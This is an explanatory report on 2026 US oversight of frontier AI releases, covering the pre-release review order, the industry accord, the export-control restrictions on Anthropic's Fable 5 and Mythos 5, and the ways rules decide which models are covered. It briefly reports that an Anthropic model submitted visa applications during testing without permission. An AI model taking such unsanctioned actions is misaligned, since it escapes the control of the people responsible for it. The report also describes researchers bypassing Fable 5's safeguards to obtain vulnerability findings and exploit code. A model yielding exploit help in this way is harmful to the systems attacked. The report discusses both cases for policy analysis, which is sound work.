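- During the 30-day review, the government limits which employees can use the model, stores it in a high-security environment and logs who gains access.
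- Officials from several offices carry out the review together.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release. Testing a nearly finished model gives better evidence about what the public will get, but it leaves the developer less time to fix problems before the planned launch.

If this account is correct, the framework differs from the order in two ways. It leaves out open models, even though their developers can't recall them, whereas the order doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. It also refers to "national security risks", which is broader than the order's "advanced cyber capabilities" and might let officials ask for a model because of what it can do in biology. Axios also found that the framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk", so a developer whose model is a borderline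 case would have to ask whether it is covered.

Axios could not find out which organisations qualify as trusted partners or whether a foreign government could be one. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unanswered which models the framework covers, who has a copy of the framework, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The available reporting also does not cover what happens when reviewers and a developer disagree about a danger.

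The order classifies the cyber tests and the threshold, which is easy to defend, since a published test would show attackers which abilities the government fears most. It doesn't classify the framework. The White House official who spoke to Axios gave only a general reason for withholding it, saying that the government doesn't broadcast everything that is unclassified. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only companies that take part get the details, so other developers have to decide whether to join a process whose terms they haven't read. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* noted this problem before the August meeting. CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had still not released the framework, and Conner found the same on 13 October.

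### CAISI's testing agreements

Before Trump signed the order, the government already had agreements, through CAISI, to test unreleased models from five major developers. JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed on 5 May 2026 to let CAISI test their models for national security risks before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar agreements, according to CSIS.

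The order does not name CAISI. It gives a consulting role to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce agency that houses CAISI. Under the order, the NSA decides which models are covered. A large developer may therefore deal with two sets of federal testers. CAISI examines the model under a standing agreement, and the NSA and its partners examine it under the order if its cyber abilities are strong enough. Semafor reported that people expected the August framework to mirror evaluations already under way, which suggests the government wanted to avoid making companies start again.

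CSIS concluded in June that the order mostly extended existing industry practice to more agencies, and doubted that it would change how developers dealt with the government. That was a fair reading of the text for the five companies with CAISI agreements, but the prediction has held up less well. Within weeks, OpenAI had narrowed the launch of GPT-5.6 at officials' request, a bigger concession than letting CAISI run tests. The order probably matters more to developers without a CAISI agreement, if they can find out whether the review applies to them.

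### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026, Trump also signed an accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but isn't part of the accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

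Trump signed an executive order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). This explains the name of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force he announced on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) lists its three vice chairs as Scott Kupor, Andrew Ferguson and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord. Michael is building a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get past a model's safeguards).

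The task force made its first demand before it had formally met. After a State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, the task force's leaders told all AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour immediately, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as a rare attempt by this administration to exert more power over the firms. But Stan reports that the task force had no new rules to back it up, so agencies would have to use their existing powers to punish a company.

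On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It also asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on AI risk. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, says the report will cover cyber threats to critical infrastructure and other systems, biological and other dual-use risks, and how developers control their models and are held accountable for them. The biological part could be important for release decisions because the June order sets a cyber threshold but no biological one. The task force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

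The accord originally contained four commitments but no deadlines. The companies and the task force agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these deadlines as follows.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
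| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards that the controls must meet |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for a first check by independent board members on whether it is keeping to the accord |

The controls are meant to keep models from getting into "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The visa incident is an example of this. The accord therefore mainly addresses what a model might do without permission, whereas the June order addresses what a person could do with it. None of the five commitments requires a company to delay a release or show a model to the government first.

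The promise to hire an auditor is the most substantial of these commitments, but it could still mean little. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The commitments as reported also don't require the findings to be published. An audit by an expert firm with full access might alert outsiders to a serious weakness in time for them to act, but a company could also keep its promise by hiring a friendly firm for a narrow job.

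### What binds a developer

The June order required federal agencies to set up the review by a deadline, but it places no duty on developers. They can decline the review without being fined under the order. Participation in the clearinghouse is also voluntary.

The accord has no legal force either. Stan reports that Trump has called it "morally binding". Semafor calls it "nonbinding" in a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Faisal (2026) adds in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it has no penalty for missing a deadline. If one of the six companies has no auditor on 1 January, the likely consequences are therefore bad publicity and disapproval from the task force. The promise to hold a board review is weaker still, because a company can keep it by trying to arrange the meeting, even if it fails.

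Displeasing the task force may still be a serious matter for a developer. Its members run or advise agencies that buy AI and hold intelligence about threats to it, and other parts of the administration can restrict exports. A company could reasonably decide that good relations are worth an auditor's fee.

### Whether the review is voluntary

Critics on both the left and the right think the word "voluntary" is misleading. Adam Conner's article for the left-leaning Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing system, even though no single step created one, because the administration now sets the standard, influences who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model. His *The Many Open Questions* makes the same case. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, calls the order a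 "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites the restrictions on Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 as proof.

The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had already warned in May that vetting models before release would give the executive branch great leverage over developers, because they couldn't earn money from a finished model until the government had vetted it. An administration could use that leverage to extract concessions unrelated to security. Cooksey reported a milder worry in the industry, that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

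*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, identifies one reason the current review process might lead to licensing. Section 3(c) rejects licensing but creates a government test of when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, which a licensing system would need. The centre sees this test as a useful foundation. Opponents of licensing may see it as the hardest part of a licensing system already in place, leaving Congress or a later president much less to build.

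Pressure may explain only part of the companies' cooperation. Firms often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, and Just Security argues that the order may increase the power of both the White House and the industry. A large developer that takes part can comment on drafts, learn the terms before smaller rivals do and help choose its model's first users.

The administration cites section 3(c), which states that the order does not authorise licensing, and White House officials have consistently called the framework voluntary. They also present the policy as part of a broader preference for innovation over regulation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) places the June order alongside Trump's removal of Biden-era AI policies and his efforts to protect developers from varying state laws. The vice president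 took the same position in his September remarks.

Critics are mostly concerned with what a developer can expect if it refuses, which this legal answer doesn't address. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the result as a "shadow AI policy", in which the administration shapes the industry case by case without spelling out the rules.

However, the restrictions on Anthropic, the limited launch of GPT-5.6 and its reported clearance on 8 July all came before the agencies had finished the framework, which complicates the critics' argument. These events show that the government was willing to intervene in releases, by order in one case and by request in the other, but not how it treats a developer that declines the completed review. Evidence of that would have to come from the government's response to a company that declined and released a covered model anyway, and neither the critics nor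 the administration has cited such a case.

Formally, a developer can release a model if officials do nothing. But OpenAI had already agreed to wait, so inaction would probably have delayed the public release of GPT-5.6 further. For that model, the request worked much like a licence requirement. Whether a request has the same effect on the next model depends largely on how much its developer fears the government's powers outside the order.

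## The legal powers to delay or withdraw a model

No federal statute requires developers to get approval before they release an AI model, so an administration that wants to delay or withdraw one must use laws Congress wrote for other purposes. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls this way against two Anthropic models. This was the first known case of its kind, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

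### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against cyber misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its deployment.

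Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the dispute to researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor. They bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how serious this was, and Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out both accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company had refused. Anthropic described a narrow bypass that revealed minor flaws, which other public models could also find.

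At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which tells a company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Commerce had often used these private letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", including its own foreign employees. Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would obtain the models, but gave no details. He also threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes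 to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

The letter left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic cut off every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Screening users at login wouldn't have been enough either because, as Greenberg Traurig points out, other companies had built such models into their own software, where foreign employees could use them indirectly. If a developer had already verified its users' citizenship, the same order might have had a much smaller effect.

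Anthropic's technical staff spent the next two weeks in talks with officials. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Anthropic tested several weaker models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and reported that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable 5. If so, this bypass added almost no risk, because attackers could have got the same help from models that stayed online. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and Commerce had published no evidence to check them against.

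The company also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also refuses more harmless coding requests, so the settlement burdened honest users too. Access returned in stages.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public | A small group of partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on a Commerce list |
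| 1 July | The public | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding more |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's letter of 26 June, which let the listed organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

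Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to future models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with computing power for testing them. Some of these promises extended work the company was already doing. Still, it made them while the government was deciding whether to let its main new product back on the market, less than a month after an executive order had disclaimed mandatory licensing. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In September, when an interviewer asked Lutnick whether he trusted the company's chief executive, he answered that Anthropic had "done what we asked" (Axios' *Lutnick* (2026)).

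### Whether export law covers a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce restrict exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. BIS applies it through detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick's first letter cited a section of the Act on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a BIS rule on items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Both concern exports of things that the law already covers, so the letter depended on three claims:

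1. An AI model is an item that Commerce can control.
2. Answering a prompt from abroad exports that item.
3. Answering a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export too.

**Is a model a controlled item?** The Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a product or software. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit this definition best, since they are the technology itself. The Biden administration put some weights on the control list in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned that rule in May. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) observes that the June letter named the models rather than their weights, which would be a first. The letter also didn't identify any controlled product that the models were necessary for. Commerce could probably fix these faults with a better letter. Mayer Brown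 suggests Commerce could also publish a general control through 0Y521, a holding category in the regulations, so that every developer would know which abilities worry the government.

Commerce has a weaker defense for skipping a procedural step. The Act allows interim controls, including a letter to one company, on technology that the government has "identified" as emerging, and the identification process must include a period for public comment, according to Justia's copy of the section. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the required process and, if not, what entitled him to bypass it. On the most natural reading, interim controls let Commerce restrict an identified technology before writing full regulations, but don't let it skip identifying the technology. Commerce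 can reply that interim controls exist so that it can act quickly.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises another possible defence, an exception for software that is already widely disseminated. This defence looks weak for Fable 5 because hundreds of millions of people could use the model but none of them had a copy. It would be much stronger for an open-weight model, so Commerce would have to act before the developer published the weights.

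Export controls may not cover answering a prompt from abroad. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), an export includes an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". When someone in Toronto sends a prompt to a model on an American server, the weights stay on the server and only the answer crosses the border. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give Commerce power over remote access. The bill suggests that the House thought Commerce lacked this power, though it may have only wanted to remove doubt.

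One possible government reply is that access allows distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If access lets a competitor copy much of a model's ability, treating access as harmless seems naive. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source. Distillation is a good reason for Congress to change the law, but the argument doesn't fit the rules BIS has written.

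The government's better reply is that some answers are controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. In that case, something the law covers does leave the country. But this argument only justifies blocking dangerous answers. To justify a total ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably separate those answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed. The letter also didn't mention particular outputs.

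**Is serving a foreigner in the United States an export?** Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's home country. BIS's *Deemed Exports* exempts permanent residents and certain protected individuals, so "foreign person" mostly means visitors and people on temporary visas.

The argument depends on the meaning of "release". Under the rule reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 734.15* (2016), a release requires an inspection that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it. A German student in Boston who asks Fable 5 to repair a spreadsheet sees neither the weights nor the program that runs them. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS also said in 2016 that potential access alone to technology isn't a release.

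By contrast, the rule applies fairly well to a foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights. But enforcing it could be self-defeating because, as Rozenshtein warned, it might keep away some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

The letter's geographical reach is also hard to defend. The military-intelligence rule names countries that include China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela, but the letter also covered users in Canada and Japan. Commerce could argue that a model sold in Canada might be diverted to China, and the rule does mention diversion. However, the rule lets BIS require licences for "specific exports", a phrase that does not naturally describe all access by all foreigners everywhere.

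Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". Harvard Law Review, which had access to the text, judged the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The objections to the letter as written seem stronger than the case for it. Commerce's authority under export law is strongest over model weights, but an order covering only weights would not have stopped the public from using Fable 5.

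R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates of equipment with serial numbers. The June episode is evidence against this for closed models, since Anthropic controlled the service and shut it down worldwide by midnight. The argument is much stronger for model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

### Emergency powers, production orders and purchasing

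The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency restrict dealings with foreigners. Unlike the export rules, it has already been used to limit online services. For example, American sanctions on Russia cover some cloud services, according to Harvard Law Review. So the government could use this law with some confidence to stop a developer from serving a sanctioned country or company.

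The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would be a poor way to withdraw a model from everyone. The act targets foreign interests, so it offers little basis for stopping an American company from serving Americans. An amendment to it also bars controls on "informational materials", which arguably include a chatbot's answers. An existing emergency order on communications technology would not help either, because it covers risky foreign products coming into the country, not American products going out.

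The Defense Production Act of 1950 helps the president secure supplies for national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require developers to report on their most powerful models. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the Act's main powers let the president put government orders ahead of private ones, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials, and compel companies to provide information. They think a court that read the Act broadly might let the government make cloud companies favour government-vetted customers, which could slow a developer that rents its computers.

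The Defense Production Act doesn't give the government the power to stop a release. It exists to increase supply, and model weights aren't scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. The Act is most useful for finding out what a developer is building. Even this use is legally uncertain, since critics said President Biden's executive order had stretched the Act, and no one tested the question in court before President Trump revoked the order.

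CAISI can't compel a delay either, because its parent agency can write technical standards but has no power to enforce them.

The remaining option is for an agency to refuse to buy a model, or to buy it only if the developer agrees to testing. These terms bind only companies that want the government's business. Anthropic had already lost Pentagon work in a dispute over military uses of its models, yet it released Fable 5.

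Federal spending can still put pressure on a company. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) compares the June executive order with the administration's Compact for Higher Education, a formally voluntary offer to universities backed by threats over grants, spending and visas. A developer may be especially cautious when it needs investors. Bloomberg reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public a few weeks before the letter arrived, at a valuation of more than $900 billion, so a long dispute with the government could have cost it far more than any lost contract.

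### Free speech

The First Amendment limits what the government can do even when a statute authorizes it to act. Courts are particularly suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens. How much this matters for AI depends on whether officials want to stop the publication of a research paper, the publication of a model's weights, or the use of a model through the developer's service.

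Research papers have the most protection. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher explain that to justify such an order, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979, the government convinced a federal court that it had met this standard, and the court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

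The government would find it much harder to block a paper on how to train a better model, because its lawyers couldn't point to known effects like those of a hydrogen bomb. Export law doesn't help, because BIS exempts research that scientists ordinarily publish. That exemption doesn't cover a company's secret training methods, so BIS has a stronger case for controlling those.

Weights probably have the least First Amendment protection, though the law is unsettled. The closest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the government said he needed a licence under arms-export law. The courts in *Bernstein* sided with him because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, but the appeals court did not extend this reasoning to object code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed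 that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should also consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it.

Mark and Scher argue that weights are closer to object code, because they instruct a machine and people don't discuss trillions of individual numbers. That seems right about the numbers themselves, but Mark and Scher acknowledge the opposing argument that a language model's function is to produce expression, so a court may not be able to separate what the model does from what it communicates. *Bernstein* isn't binding, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. A developer who wanted to publish weights would have at least a respectable case.

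Use through the developer's service falls somewhere in between. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a model's text as the speech of the person using it, much as they would treat a document written with any other tool. People also have a right to receive information. A rule that requires approval before anyone can use a model might therefore be an administrative prior restraint. Courts accept these if officials apply clear standards and decide promptly, a court can review the decision, and the government has to justify a refusal. Lutnick's letters would do badly on this test because they required Anthropic to apply for permission but set no standard for approval and no deadline for a decision.

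The government would answer that it was restricting a dangerous tool, not anyone's opinions. If a court agreed, it would apply a test that is easier for the government to meet: whether the rule was substantially related to an important public interest. Governments have often won software cases this way. Courts have allowed a prosecution for exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software and upheld limits on files for making guns at home.

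If a court instead decided that a rule singled out certain subjects, such as instructions for making pathogens, the government would need a compelling reason and a narrow rule. It might well have a compelling reason, since in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups in peaceful skills such as conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. A rule requiring a filter that blocks weapon instructions could be narrow enough, but a rule that stopped all foreigners from asking a model about any subject would be very hard to defend as narrow.

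### Major questions and administrative procedure

Agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and recent Supreme Court decisions have made it harder for them to claim new powers under old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political importance. The Court applied the doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), which concerned a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher have no doubt that a general approval system for AI models would raise a major question, because private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. Just Security similarly concludes that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt to make the review in the June executive order compulsory, because the order cites no statute.

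A letter to one company is a smaller step than a licensing system for an industry, and Congress clearly gave Commerce power over emerging technologies. The doctrine may therefore be a weaker objection to the Anthropic letter than to a series of letters covering every leading developer.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright* (2024) could matter more because it ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive, but they consider, among other things, whether the agency has held it consistently. Commerce would have to explain why remote access became an export in June 2026 after three BIS opinions had treated it differently.

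Administrative procedure usually slows agencies down too. Before making an important rule, an agency sends a draft to the White House for a review of up to 90 days, takes public comments for 30 to 60 days, and sends the final version back for up to 90 more days. If every stage takes the full time, the process lasts 240 days, not counting drafting, and developers can release several models in that time. An agency can skip the comment period if it has "good cause". Courts accepted this for a 2003 aviation security rule that responded to the September 11 attacks, but they interpret the exception narrowly.

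Export controls avoid most of these delays. *Sec. 4821* (Justia, 2024) exempts export-control decisions from the general federal requirements for public comment and the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. This is a large part of their appeal to an administration that wants to act quickly. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded the Act or violated the Constitution, but it can't make the usual claim that an agency acted unreasonably on the evidence. This was a serious disadvantage for Anthropic, whose main complaint was that officials had misjudged a minor bypass.

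Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, 11 days after the models went offline. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports its claim that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the filing through its deal with Anthropic, so both models came back without a judge deciding whether the order was lawful.

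## Deciding which models to cover

The June letters restricted two models by name. A general rule has to describe models that nobody has built yet, clearly enough for a developer to tell whether its next model will be covered. American rules and bills use four kinds of test, often combined: how much computation went into training the model, what the model can do, how much money its developer earns or spends, and what the model is for.

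### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of additions and multiplications used to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order set its general threshold at 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn (2026) note in *Beyond FLOPs* that this figure was meant to be temporary, but it is still in use after the order ended. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (text published by Counsel Stack). New York's RAISE Act will use the same figure from 1 January 2027.

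One attraction of this test is that a developer can apply it before training starts. For most language models, a good estimate is:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, mostly its weights, and a token is a word or part of a word. The 6 is there because, for each token, the training program performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens would need:

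6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

That is 10% below the threshold. Training on 34 trillion tokens would bring the total to 1.02 × 10^26, so the model would be covered even though it would probably be only slightly more capable. Any numerical threshold has this problem. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, who criticize compute thresholds, want a clear rule, because a test with several qualitative parts would leave developers too uncertain.

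A bigger problem is that developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. If the same reduction held for the model above, 1.5 × 10^25 operations would be enough, far below the threshold.

Developers often continue training a model after the original run, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. California includes this training in the total, so the model in the example would reach the threshold after another 10^25 operations, perhaps months after its release. But the total counts all training equally, even though a modest amount of training in finding software flaws could add more dangerous ability than a much larger amount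 of training on general text.

A threshold based on training computation doesn't count the computation a model uses when it runs. Many models solve harder problems when they have longer to reason or can make many attempts, so a model just under the threshold that works on a problem for an hour may do better than a covered model that answers at once.

Distilled models are also hard to cover, because a model trained on another model's answers can acquire much of that model's ability with a fraction of the compute. New York's original law addressed this by also covering models distilled from a frontier model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that a later amendment removed this clause, so a distilled model is now covered only if its own training uses more than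 10^26 operations.

### Measured ability

The June 2026 executive order instead uses a test of "advanced cyber capabilities" to define "covered frontier models". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this a sturdier basis for review than the one in Biden's order. In principle that is right, because the test measures what officials are worried about. It would cover a cheap distilled model that can break into a bank's computers, but not a huge model that can't. But nobody can measure a model's ability until there is a model to test, and by then the developer has spent most of the money.

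Because the test and its threshold are classified, developers can't train a model to score just below it, but they also can't plan launches properly. A company that wants to launch in the spring may have to promise customers a date without knowing whether officials will ask for 30 days with the model first. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) and Pillsbury (2026) advise developers to assess whether their planned models could be covered, but law firms can't tell clients what score would make a model covered.

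Large companies already in regular contact with officials can more easily ask them about an unfinished model. The agencies could help other developers by publishing a safe harbour, a score on public tests below which they would not treat a model as covered. This would give attackers little useful information, since it would identify only the models that the government considers harmless.

A cyber test may still catch many of the general-purpose models that are dangerous in biology, because leading models have been improving at both. But that overlap would be a coincidence, and the test would miss a model built for biologists and trained on little code. A high cyber score also doesn't show whether a model's biology capabilities need review. The simplest remedy is to add a separate biology threshold and cover any model that meets either one. The biology threshold would be harder to set than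 the cyber one, because testers can check within minutes whether an exploit works, while checking a biological design may take weeks of laboratory work.

### Small models built for biology

The House of Representatives' FRONTIER Act covers only models that are "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. California's law has the same three conditions. Both therefore exempt specialised biological design tools, such as those that only design proteins, however much compute their developers used.

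Biden's order set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. By the formula above, training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which passes the biology threshold but is less than 1/800 of the general one. A Treasury Department rule on investment in Chinese AI companies still makes a similar distinction. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that it bans certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data are mainly biological sequences.

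Governor Gavin Newsom argued in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. The case for covering design tools has since become stronger, because general-purpose models can now operate them. GPT-6.2 relied on specialised models for its protein designs, and a user with little training might get the same kind of help.

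On the other hand, a small university team can build such a tool, and most of these tools have nothing to do with weapons. A threshold based on sequence data treats a model of plant enzymes like a model of human viruses. It would make more sense to decide whether to cover a small tool based on what it can design or the pathogen data it was trained on, and to start by requiring developers to send the government a short notice. Exempting every narrow tool seems hard to justify when some can already redesign toxins.

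### Intended use

Some laws cover AI systems based on how people use them. Colorado's SB24-205, passed in 2024, applies to systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "a consequential decision" in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. Model size doesn't matter, so the law could cover a simple program that screens job applicants.

This approach suits harms from businesses using AI as intended. It works poorly against attacks, because developers don't market their models for that purpose and attackers don't disclose their plans. A rule that covered only models intended for hacking would miss Mythos, which Anthropic gave to its partners for defence.

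### Revenue and spending

Lawmakers use financial tests, which don't measure danger, to spare developers that can't afford lawyers and auditors. California's SB 53 puts extra duties on "large frontier developers", which train models above the compute threshold and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first added a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. A later analysis by the same committee (2025) lists the increase to $500 million among the concessions to the bill's opponents. New York has since adopted the $500 million test, and Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* says that in practice it applies to only a handful of companies.

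The FRONTIER Act classifies frontier developers by both revenue and spending. A developer is "large" if, over the previous 36 months, it "had gross revenues in excess of $50,000,000" and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The lower revenue threshold averages less than $17 million a year, so the spending threshold will matter more for most companies.

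A revenue test can miss a well-funded lab that sells nothing. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* criticizes a June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, for this and gives Safe Superintelligence as an example. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft applied a revenue threshold even to its basic category of "frontier developer". The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft, partly fixes this by making any company that trains a model above 10^26 operations a frontier developer with some duties. But a company that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing still wouldn't count as a large one. Congress could close this gap by making high spending enough on its own to qualify a company as large.

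### A line too low and a line too high

In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The bill would classify models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks objected that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

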